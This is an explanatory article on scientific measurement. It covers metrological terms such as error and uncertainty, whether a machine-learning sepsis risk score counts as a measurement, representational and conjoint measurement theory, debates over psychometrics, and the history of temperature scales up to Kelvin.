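# Measurement in science: how quantities are defined, calibrated and validated, and whether machine-learning outputs count as measurements

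## What is a measurement, and what does a machine-learning model produce?

Measurement is the activity of finding out how much of some property a thing has, usually with an instrument and usually in numbers. Physicists measure masses and durations, economists measure inflation, and psychologists measure depression with questionnaires. Metrologists look after units and standards, calibrate instruments and work out how much to trust a result. Philosophers of measurement ask what makes measurement possible and what justifies drawing a conclusion about the world from a number on an instrument. Some researchers have recently begun to treat the outputs of machine-learning models, programs that engineers fit to past data, as measurements too. Whether they should depends on what a measurement is.

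### From a reading to a claim

Suppose a digital thermometer in a living room displays 21.3, and someone reads it and, after some thought, records the room's temperature as 21 ± 0.5 °C. Most of the vocabulary of measurement describes the steps between the displayed number and the recorded result. The standard source for that vocabulary is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which is maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a committee of eight international bodies. The published edition is the third, as corrected in 2012, according to the committee's page at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)*.

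Temperature is a quantity, a property whose amounts people can compare. JCGM's entry for *quantity* adds that one can express the amount as a number and a reference. The reference is usually a unit, such as the degree Celsius for temperature, but it can also be a procedure. For example, the number given for the Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel has meaning only relative to a prescribed test. In practice, people use the word "quantity" both for temperature in general and for the temperature of a particular room at three o'clock.

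JCGM defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" (entry *measurand*). The word "intended" matters because the instrument may respond to a different quantity. "The temperature of the room" is a loose specification, since the air near the ceiling is warmer than the air near the floor. If someone wants the air temperature at head height in the middle of the room, a sensor on a shelf by the wall responds to a slightly different temperature. JCGM's own example is a steel rod. An engineer wants its length at 20 °C, but the workshop is at 23 °C and the rod has expanded, so she measures its length at 23 °C and calculates its length at 20 °C. The instrument can also cause the difference, as when a voltmeter draws current from a battery and lowers the voltage it is meant to measure. The second edition of the VIM defined the measurand as the particular quantity subject to measurement,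 which made this distinction harder to draw.

The 21.3 on the display is an indication, the final state of the instrument. Indications need not look anything like the quantity of interest. In an old thermometer the indication is the height of a mercury column, and in a questionnaire it is a tick in a box. (In JCGM's entry *indication* the term covers the value that an instrument provides, where philosophers tend to mean the state of the instrument; little hangs on this here.)

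"The room is 21 ± 0.5 °C" is a measurement outcome, a claim about the room. Metrologists call it a measurement result, and according to JCGM's entry *measurement result*, it normally consists of a value and an uncertainty. Inferring it from the indication requires assuming that the sensor has settled to the air temperature, that no sunlight is falling on it, and that it still behaves as it did at its last calibration. Under different assumptions, the same indication supports a different claim. If sunlight has been falling on the sensor for an hour, a sensible person who sees 21.3 might write 19 ± 2 °C.

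Error is easily confused with uncertainty. JCGM's entry *measurement error* defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. If the thermometer shows 20.3 °C in a water bath that a much better instrument has established to be at 20.0 °C, the error is 0.3 °C. The living room has no such reference. The error there is the difference from the true temperature, and it is unknown because nobody knows the true temperature independently of measuring it.

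Part of an error may be systematic, which for JCGM means that it stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The rest is random and, as JCGM defines it, varies unpredictably. The difference matters because of what averaging does. Write each reading as

reading = T + s + r

where T is the true temperature, s the systematic error and r the random error, different each time. The average of many readings is T + s plus the average of the r's, and that last term shrinks towards zero as the readings pile up. The s stays exactly where it was. A thermometer that always reads 0.3 too high will still read 0.3 too high after a thousand readings, and very consistently. The cure is a correction, and a correction requires knowing about s from somewhere other than the readings themselves. The water bath supplied it here: 21.3 − 0.3 = 21.0.

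The ± 0.5 is the uncertainty, which describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand, given what is known. JCGM's entry *measurement uncertainty* includes parts that come from systematic effects as well as random ones. Some parts are estimated from the statistics of repeated readings and others from certificates, experience or theory. Suppose the scatter of readings contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the calibration 0.2 °C, and the difference between the shelf and the middle of the room another 0.1 °C. If these are independent, their squares add, which gives a combined standard deviation of √0.06, or about 0.245 °C. Doubling that, a common convention, gives 0.49, which rounds to 0.5. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the interval should cover the true value about 95% of the time. A result can have a large uncertainty and, by luck, no error.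 It is worse for a result to have a small stated uncertainty and a large systematic error that nobody has thought of.

Metrologists currently disagree about how to define uncertainty. During the drafting of a fourth edition of the VIM, some wanted to redefine it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", which would have made it a state of knowledge instead of a mathematical parameter. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that about 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favour, and half also said that they needed more justification to form an opinion. The two working groups could not agree, so the drafters kept the old definition. The draft went to a ballot that closed on 14 July 2026, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99*, a catalogue page with a sample of the text, lists it as not yet published.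 The draft keeps the existing definition of measurement but drops the word "magnitude" from the definition of quantity, and distinguishes quantities by the comparisons they permit, such as differences and ratios.

### Why there is no agreed definition

Metrologists officially define measurement as the process of "experimentally obtaining one or more quantity values" that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. The notes to JCGM's entry *measurement* add that this requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system. Measurement does not apply to properties that only sort things into kinds, such as blood group. But JCGM interprets "experimentally" broadly, to include models and calculations with a theoretical basis as well as direct physical comparison.

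Philosophers have no equivalent definition of measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most of them would accept that measuring involves interacting with a concrete system in order to represent aspects of it in abstract terms, such as numbers or classes. This is too broad to serve as a definition, because it covers glancing at a bird and classing it as a sparrow, which few people would call a measurement. It may also be too narrow, because scientists measure some things that are not concrete in any obvious sense, such as the average household or an electron at complete rest.

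What philosophers have instead is several bodies of work, which the encyclopedia groups roughly as follows:

- Mathematical theorists treat measurement as a mapping from relations among things (this rod is longer than that one) to relations among numbers.
- Operationalists and conventionalists treat it as a set of operations that give a quantity term its meaning or regulate its use, with some of the rules being matters of human agreement.
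- Realists treat it as the estimation of properties or relations that exist independently of anyone's mind.
- Information-theoretic authors treat an instrument as something like a communication channel, and measurement as gathering and interpreting information about a system.
- Model-based authors treat it as the coherent assignment of values to parameters in a theoretical or statistical model of a process.

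These five accounts mostly answer different questions. For the thermometer, one question is about scales: whether the step from 20 to 21 degrees is the same size as the step from 21 to 22. Others are what the word "temperature" means, whether the room had a temperature before anyone checked, and why the display is evidence for the claim about the room. A philosopher could combine a mathematical theory of scales with realism about temperature and a model-based account of evidence without contradiction. The questions are not fully separate, though. Operationalists have often been anti-realists as well, and model-based authors reject the idea, common among mathematical theorists, that the relations numbers represent must be observable before anyone measures.

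The question about evidence matters most for machine learning, and Eran Tal, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has done more than any other philosopher to connect the two. He holds a research chair in data ethics at McGill University and has worked with psychometricians on patient questionnaires, the subject of his Psychometric Society talk *A Pragmatist Account of Patient-Reported Mental Health Measurement*. His central claim is that to measure is to assign values to parameters in an idealised model of the whole measurement process, using an instrument's indications as evidence. Those values deserve belief when the model fits background theory about the quantity and when different instruments, settings and models give consistent results.

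On this view, the assumptions about sunlight and settling time are part of the measurement, and calibration is also a form of modelling. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, described the wider research programme as "epistemological, coherentist, practice-oriented and model-based". "Coherentist" here means that theory and instruments support each other through gradual mutual correction, with no starting point free of presuppositions. Whether that support is good enough is disputed, but the account is appealing for thinking about algorithms because it makes whether a number counts as a measurement depend on the inference behind it. It therefore does not rule out a computer program merely because the program lacks a physical sensing material, such as the mercury in a thermometer.

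### Where a risk score comes from

Supervised learning is the most common way to build a predictive program from data. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and has the records of 50,000 past stays. An engineer takes a set of inputs, called features, from each record, such as age, heart rate, body temperature and white-cell count. She also takes a label, the recorded answer that the model has to reproduce. The label is 1 if the chart shows a diagnosis of sepsis within the following 48 hours and 0 if it does not.

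The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. One of the simplest kinds multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and computes the score, a number between 0 and 1, as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of −0.85 gives a score of 0.30.

Training means adjusting the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A common way to quantify the fit is to assign a penalty of −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the score. For a score of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20 if the chart goes on to record sepsis and 0.36 if it does not. The computer changes the weights in small steps that lower the average penalty over the training records.

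This procedure would produce a score of 0.3 if, for example, ten training patients had identical features and three of them had the label 1. The model has to give all ten the same score, p, and the total penalty, −3 ln(p) − 7 ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.3, the share of ones. Real patients are almost never identical, so in practice the model pools patients that its formula treats as similar. A different formula or selection of features would pool them differently and could give the same person a different score.

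A model can do well on its training records by memorising their quirks. The engineer therefore keeps some records out of training, say 10,000 of the 50,000, as a test set, and compares the model's scores for them with their labels. This check establishes only how well the scores agree with the labels, which can be wrong. If a doctor treated a case of sepsis and nobody entered the diagnosis, the record is labelled 0, and a score near zero for that patient counts as correct.

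The hospital is satisfied with the test and starts using the model. The model takes a new patient's features as input, and a nurse's screen shows a risk of 0.3.

In some ways this resembles the thermometer. Calibrated instruments produced several of the inputs, and a formula connects them to the output. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that where the information of interest is a quantity, the learned formula would be what metrologists call a measurement model, the relation between input quantities and a measurand. Unlike the thermometer's formula, it comes from training data and not purely from physical intuition or laws. JCGM reads "experimentally" generously enough that being a calculation doesn't rule the score out as a measurement. Lacking a unit doesn't rule it out either, since metrologists already recognise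 quantities with the unit one.

The difficulty is in specifying the measurand. The person with the thermometer could say what she wanted to know before she looked at the display, and could use that description to decide which corrections to make. The hospital specified a label, which may not record what doctors want to know. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) treats this mismatch as a problem for metrology as much as for computer science. Psychologists have a similar worry about questionnaires, and use "validation" to mean the work of showing that a test measures what they intend it to measure.

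*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) distinguishes predictors from measurement functions by how people interpret a model's output. A predictor approximates a target that someone has defined independently of the learning. If people instead take the output to represent an underlying quantity, they are treating the model as a measurement function. The paper argues that no external rule then determines which quantity the output represents, and that it depends partly on the training data, the type of model and the fitting procedure.

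This case also has no obvious counterpart to the water bath. Two days later, the patient's chart will contain a 1 or a 0 for sepsis, never 0.3. The number might describe her present condition, a real chance of sepsis that she has whether or not anyone computes it. It might describe earlier patients with similar records, three in ten of whom had the diagnosis in their charts. Or it might be a well-informed guess about what someone will enter on a form. Is the 0.3 a measurement, and if so, what does it measure?

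## When can numbers represent a property?

Suppose the hospital's model gives one patient a score of 0.3 and another a score of 0.6. The second score is twice the first, but the second patient doesn't necessarily have twice as much of anything. Similarly, water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86. Mathematical theories of measurement specify the conditions under which relations among numbers, such as "twice" or "the sum of", correspond to relations among things. The most influential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the representational theory of measurement, which grew out of the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work in the 1950s.

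### Laying rods end to end

Anyone with a set of straight rods can do two things without using numbers. She can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and she can lay them end to end to make a longer one. Write a ≥ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and a ∘ b for the rod that results from joining them. To represent length by numbers is to find a function φ that gives every rod a positive number, such that

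- a ≥ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and
- φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

Mathematicians call such a function a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. The same scheme applies to weights on a balance, where the heavier pan drops and combining two weights means putting them in the same pan.

Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist, worked out conditions for such a function in 1887, and the mathematician Otto Hölder improved on them in 1901. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give a version close to Hölder's:

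- Weak order: one can compare any two rods, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c.
- Monotonicity: if a ≥ b and c ≥ d, then a ∘ c ≥ b ∘ d.
- Associativity: when joining three rods, it makes no difference which two one joins first.
- Positivity: a joined rod is longer than either of its parts.
- Solvability: if a is longer than b, there is some rod short enough to fit in the gap.
- The Archimedean condition: enough copies of any rod, end to end, will exceed any other rod, so no rod is infinitely longer than another.

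These are claims about rods, and the corresponding claims about other things can be false. Pouring together two buckets of water at 30 °C gives water at 30 °C, so positivity fails for temperature if joining means mixing. Most of the conditions must hold wherever φ exists. For example, "at least as long as" must be transitive because ≥ is transitive for numbers. Solvability is an exception, since five rods in a drawer have lengths whether or not a sixth rod could make up the difference in length between two of them.

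The numbers come from counting. We pick a rod e, assign it the number 1, and lay copies of it end to end. If rod b is longer than 27 copies and shorter than 28, then φ(b) is between 27 and 28. Repeating this with a rod a tenth as long might show that φ(b) is between 27.4 and 27.5, and still shorter rods would narrow the range further. The Archimedean condition ensures that the counting always stops.

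The only free choice in this procedure was the unit e. Helmholtz showed that any two functions that satisfy both requirements differ by a constant multiplier, just as a length in centimetres is 2.54 times the same length in inches. The truth of "this rod is three times as long as that one" therefore doesn't depend on the unit, but "this rod's length is 12" means nothing without a unit. Using addition to represent joining rods is also partly a matter of convenience. If surveyors recorded exp(φ(a)) instead of φ(a), the numbers would still put the rods in the same order, and joining two rods would correspond to multiplying their numbers.

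In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell called measurement by ordering and joining "fundamental", because it does not require measuring anything else first. Length, weight and duration can be measured this way, and so can electrical resistance, since one can join resistors in series. He called other measurement "derived", such as calculating density from mass and volume, or finding temperature from the volume of a column of mercury. Campbell was distinguishing between procedures, so a derived magnitude could become fundamental if someone found a way of joining instances of it.

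Psychology seemed to have no equivalent of laying rods end to end, because nobody can join one sensation of loudness to another in that way. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether sensation could be measured. Narens and Luce report that a majority of the committee, of which Campbell was a member, declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, instead described the committee's 19 members as disagreeing mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens had a stake in the debate, since the committee had used his loudness scale as its test case.

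### Scales and averages

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed to settle the question with a broad definition of measurement as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He thought the useful question was which kind of scale the rules produced, and he sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example | A statistic it permits |
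|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different kind | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts | Most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Mean |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass, temperature in kelvins | Coefficient of variation |

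Stevens's rule for statistics was that a result should hold under every change of numbers the scale allows. Suppose two critics rate two restaurants, and their ratings record only order. The first restaurant gets a 1 and a 4, and the second gets two 2s, so the first has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. Now relabel the ratings so that 1 stays 1, 2 becomes 5 and 4 becomes 6. The new labels carry the same information because they keep the same order, but now the second restaurant has the higher average, 5 to 3.5. Which average is higher therefore depends on the choice of labels rather than on the food.

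The median is more robust to relabelling than the average. If a third critic gives the restaurants a 4 and a 2, the medians are 4 and 2 under the old labels and 6 and 5 under the new ones, so the first restaurant stays ahead, although the averages still change places. Some comparisons of averages also hold under any increasing relabelling. Ratings of 3 and 4 always have a higher average than two 2s, because both are higher than 2.

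Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, and Stevens granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians still argue over how far the type of scale should restrict the choice of statistics.

Stevens's scheme was weaker on how to decide which type of scale one has. He asked listeners to give numbers in proportion to how loud tones seemed, and took the answers to form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce object that establishing this takes more than intuition. One has to state what must be true of the listeners' responses for ratios of their numbers to mean something, and then check it. Stevens also had no argument for why these types of scale should turn up rather than others. Mathematicians later supplied part of one by showing that, for measurement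 onto the real numbers, the only types with many symmetries but not too many are ratio scales, interval scales and one type in between.

### Finding equal steps without joining anything

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that fundamental measurement does not require joining objects together, as Campbell had thought. Their method, conjoint measurement, applies to things that vary in two respects and needs only an ordering of the combined effect.

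Heat and humidity both contribute to discomfort. Suppose someone finds 20 °C at 60% humidity exactly as uncomfortable as 24 °C at 30%. For her, the step from 30% to 60% humidity adds as much discomfort as the step from 20 °C to 24 °C. She then looks for the temperature that, at 30% humidity, matches 24 °C at 60%, and finds that it is 27 °C. The steps from 20 to 24 °C and from 24 to 27 °C match the same step in humidity, so they add equal amounts of discomfort, although one is four degrees and the other three. By continuing in this way, she can build a scale of equal steps in discomfort. The degrees and percentages only label the conditions. The result is an interval scale for each factor, since the zero and the size of the step are arbitrary.

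All this assumes that the two contributions add: that there are numbers f for temperatures and g for humidities such that the order of discomfort is the order of f + g. That assumption has consequences that one can test using order alone. The best known is double cancellation. For any temperatures a, b, c and humidities x, y, z,

if (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x).

The reason is that the two premises can be written as f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding them puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling those terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

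An ordering can look sensible and still fail this test. In the following invented example, someone has ranked nine conditions from 1 (most comfortable) to 9 (least comfortable).

| | 30% humidity | 60% humidity | 90% humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 °C | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 °C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Higher temperature is always worse, and so is higher humidity. But 20 °C at 60% is worse than 25 °C at 30% (ranked 3 against 2), and 25 °C at 90% is worse than 30 °C at 60% (8 against 7), so 20 °C at 90% should be at least as bad as 30 °C at 30%. It is ranked less bad (5 against 6), so no choice of f and g can reproduce this table.

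Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an additive scale also requires other conditions. For example, the order of the temperatures must be the same at every humidity, and no step in one factor can be infinitely large compared with a step in the other. Real judgements also contain mistakes, and a single reversed pair may be one of them. Still, the method applies to a good deal of physics. The volume of a fixed amount of gas is proportional to its temperature divided by its pressure. Taking logarithms turns that division into a subtraction, so one can recover additive scales for temperature and pressure from the ordering of volumes.

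### Does anyone check that abilities are quantities?

Conjoint measurement removed the main reason for thinking psychological quantities impossible, but it did not show that any exist. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of constructing procedures to estimate how much of it there is. He argues that anyone who claims to measure an attribute takes on both tasks, and that psychologists have adopted a special definition of measurement that draws attention away from the scientific one.

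A pupil with 20 right answers on a reading test has twice as many right answers as a pupil with 10. But these counts don't establish whether going from 10 to 15 takes the same increase in reading ability as going from 15 to 20. Reading ability may have only an order, with no fact about how large the differences are. Gustav Fechner faced a similar question in 1860, when he built a scale of sensation by assuming that all just noticeable differences between sensations are equal.

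Michell calls this failure "pathology". In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) defines a science as pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it, and then ignore that they have done so. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, Michell (2008) adds that psychometricians, who study the theory of psychological tests, hardly recognise that the hypothesis of quantity exists. His judgement is severe partly because of his philosophy of number. He holds that real numbers are ratios between quantities and that to measure is to discover such ratios, so if an attribute has none, no scoring method can find them. Someone who thinks of a scale as a useful formal scheme, as Stevens did, will be less alarmed.

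Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that modern psychometricians do test the hypothesis, but always together with other assumptions. Physicists rarely test a hypothesis alone either. In item response models, of which the Rasch model is the best known, the chance of a right answer depends on a person's position on a quantitative scale. If the model fits the answers badly, that counts against all its assumptions together, including the assumption that the attribute is quantitative.

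In his rejoinder the same year, Michell pointed to the role of random error in these models. Without the error, an answer shows only whether a person's ability exceeds the question's difficulty, which is information about order. Information about distances comes from the assumed shape of the error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that the hypothesis can be tested, but a good fit supports it only as far as the assumption about error is credible. Their defence also doesn't cover the many researchers who add up questionnaire answers without fitting such a model.

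### Where the structure comes from

Physical measurements can violate the axioms too. On a balance with some friction, weight a may balance b, b may balance c, and c may balance d, although a is plainly heavier than d. Taken at face value, these results mean that "equally heavy" is not transitive and that the weights fail the first of Hölder's conditions. Physicists instead attribute the results to the balance and build a better one, relying on beliefs about mass and friction that they did not get from the raw comparisons.

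Eran Tal's *Two Myths of Representational Measurement* (2021) argues that theory shapes the data from the start in physics, so raw comparisons do not come first. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes two beliefs that Tal finds at odds with this practice. One is that scientists can read the structure of a property directly off non-numerical data and assign numbers afterwards. The other is that they must map such independently obtained data to numbers to detect that a property is quantitative.

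Davide Rizza, a philosopher at the University of East Anglia, accepts much of this as a criticism of one picture of measurement, but denies that the mathematics depends on that picture. Some theorems start from numerical data, such as the numbers listeners give to sounds, and recover a non-numerical ordering of intervals. Others represent properties without a single structure-preserving map. He thinks that in physics the theory is most useful for showing how the scales of quantities restrict the form of the laws that connect them, and that experimenters need not follow it when they build instruments.

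Rizza gives examples of the theory's more direct use in psychology. When experimenters ask listeners to produce a sound midway in loudness between two others, the result depends consistently on which of the two they hear first, so a theory of such averages cannot ignore the order. In 1996 Louis Narens derived a condition that experimenters could check for Stevens's method of asking for numbers: making a tone "twice as loud" and then "three times as loud" should lead to the same level as making those changes in the reverse order. Later experiments confirmed it. Michell says psychologists neglect this sort of test.

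Rizza's defence succeeds for the theorems, which state what must be true of a property for sums or ratios of its values to be meaningful, but not how to find out whether it is true. Tal's criticism still applies to anyone who expects to validate a measurement using the axioms without also relying on theory.

In *The Metaphysics of Quantities* (2020), the philosopher J. E. Wolff uses the same mathematics to define what a quantity is, rather than how to measure one. Wolff's definition relies on translations, which shift every value of an attribute at once while preserving the attribute's structure. Moving every date a week later preserves the intervals between dates, and multiplying every length by 1.5 preserves the order and sums of lengths. For Wolff, an attribute is quantitative if its translations form an Archimedean ordered group, which roughly means that the shifts can be combined, undone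 and ranked by size, and that no shift is infinitely larger than another. A merely ordinal attribute fails this test because it can be stretched freely. One shift may move low values further than another shift does but high values less far, so neither is the larger. The definition gives no special role to joining objects together, so psychological attributes could count as quantities if they have the right structure.

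*The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* shows that the number system used to represent mass or length is, in a sense, conventional. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that lengths or masses have the structure of the real numbers. The choice of number system also affects which types of scale are possible. Rizza notes that the result that leaves only ratio scales, interval scales and one type in between depends on using the real numbers, and that many more types are possible on the rational numbers.

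## How can a quantity be defined before anyone can measure it?

Celsius temperature is an interval scale only if the step from 20 to 21 degrees is the same size as the step from 70 to 71. The marks on a mercury thermometer are evenly spaced, so its steps are equal if mercury expands by the same amount for every equal rise in temperature. To check this, someone would have to warm mercury through a series of equal rises, but they would need a thermometer already known to be accurate to tell whether the rises were equal.

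The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic (lawlike) measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of that name, breaks the problem into steps. We want to know a quantity X that we cannot observe, such as temperature, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a mercury column. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). To test whether f has the right form, we would need independent values of X to compare with the values of Y, and we have none. Many philosophers call this the coordination problem, and it arises for many quantities besides temperature. In Tal's example, testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way of measuring mass, and checking that the method is reliable requires knowing how mass relates to force and motion.

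This matters mainly because different liquids give different readings. Suppose a maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 on each in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. In the same bath, the three thermometers will read roughly as follows, according to Chang's figures.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
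|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water only because the maker calibrated them to agree there. This calibration assumes that each of those points is always at the same temperature. Between them the thermometers give different readings, so at most one can be right.

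### Settling it by definition

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". Under this view, called operationalism, the mercury and alcohol thermometers in the table do not disagree. They measure different quantities, mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature, and each reading is correct for its own quantity. Bridgman applied the same reasoning to length and concluded that, strictly speaking, a ruler and a timed light pulse measure two different quantities.

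If a thermometer's readings define temperature, the thermometer cannot be wrong. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, objects that when an operation defines a quantity, nobody can ask whether the operation measures it well, and a second instrument cannot serve as a check because it measures a different quantity. The problem is worst when scientists extend a scale. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so measuring lower temperatures requires another instrument, which for a strict operationalist introduces a new concept. Bridgman allowed two quantities to share a name while their operations agreed within experimental error, but below −39 °C the mercury thermometer gives no readings to compare with the new instrument's. He later conceded that operations are necessary but not sufficient for meaning, so these objections apply mainly to his early slogan.

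Conventionalists kept a single concept of temperature and stipulated how to apply it. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. Once they choose mercury, it expands evenly by definition, and an alcohol thermometer that reads 44 when the mercury reads 50 is wrong by 6 degrees. Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about length in 1927. If a force shrank a measuring rod whenever someone carried it across a room, and shrank everything else in proportion, no experiment could reveal the change. He concluded that "a rod keeps its length when transported" is a rule for using the word "length" and is therefore neither true nor false.

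Conventionalism handles error better than operationalism does, at least for instruments other than the standard. It explains less well why scientists replace standards. If the choice of thermometer fluid were arbitrary, changing it would be like switching from feet to metres, and scientists would have no reason to spend years on experiments to decide it. A conventionalist can answer that some choices make the laws of physics simpler. Tal replies that this still leaves out the experiments that narrowed the choice, and how new standards gradually correct old ones while staying compatible with them. For temperature, those experiments took much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

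### Mixing water, and other ways to find the right fluid

Members of a Florentine academy began making thermometers by sealing alcohol in thin glass tubes in about 1650, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution*. For decades, makers used largely unrelated scales. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

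In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published an attempt to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point must give a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. In that mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was the closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had surely given us the metal for making thermometers.

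The reasoning works only if warming a given amount of water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808. Like most people at the time, he thought of heat as a fluid, called caloric, and held that a body's capacity for caloric decreases when its volume does. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, so he thought the mixture must be warmer than De Luc supposed. René-Just Haüy, who held a different version of the caloric theory, had argued in 1803 that it must be cooler. De Luc could not answer either of them by experiment without a thermometer that all three accepted.

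In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove from theory that the air thermometer measures temperature correctly. From assumptions about how particles of caloric repel one another, he concluded that the pressure of a gas is P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature is T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P/T = (K₁/K₂)ρ. Since density is inversely proportional to volume, a gas at constant pressure must then expand in exact proportion to its temperature, as the air thermometer requires. The mathematics is correct, but physicists later abandoned caloric, so anyone who had trusted the air thermometer for Laplace's reasons would have needed a different justification.

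### Regnault asks for less

In 1847, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault published a test of thermometers that needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement Chang calls comparability. Glass expands when heated, as mercury does, so Regnault made mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer. Here are the readings in °C for two of the glasses.

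| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees, so they cannot both give the true temperature. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled one with air at a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at 0 °C and another at 583 mm, and up to about 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. This agreement did not extend to all gases. A thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at around 320 °C.

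Regnault's method was also partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes so that he could correct for it. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that a small error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and that mercury and air thermometers agreed well at the low temperatures involved. Moreover, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, regardless of how he had arrived at them.

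The one substantial assumption left is that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify it. We keep it because we cannot accept anything that violates it as real, but it could still be false.

Regnault's method also depended on luck, because two types of thermometer might have passed his test but disagreed with each other, or no type might have passed. According to NYU's slides, he did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and his test could not have shown this. If someone re-marked every air thermometer in Paris by the same uneven rule, squeezing the degrees together at the top, the thermometers would agree just as well as before. Comparability can eliminate a bad kind of instrument, but it cannot determine the function f, and to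 that extent Mach was right that a choice remained.

### A definition without a fluid

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was unhappy that the best available scale depended on the behaviour of one particular substance. He proposed a definition that mentioned none in 1848 and revised it in the 1850s. It uses an ideal heat engine, one that runs without friction or any other waste. The engine takes in heat Q₁ from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives out the remaining heat Q₂ to something cold. According to the theory that Thomson took over from Sadi Carnot, the ratio of the two heats depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. Thomson therefore defined the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the heats:

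T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Suppose such an engine, running between boiling water and melting ice, gives out 273 units of heat to the ice for every 373 it takes from the water. The two temperatures are then in the ratio 373 to 273. If we also set the difference between them at 100 degrees, they must be 373 and 273 degrees.

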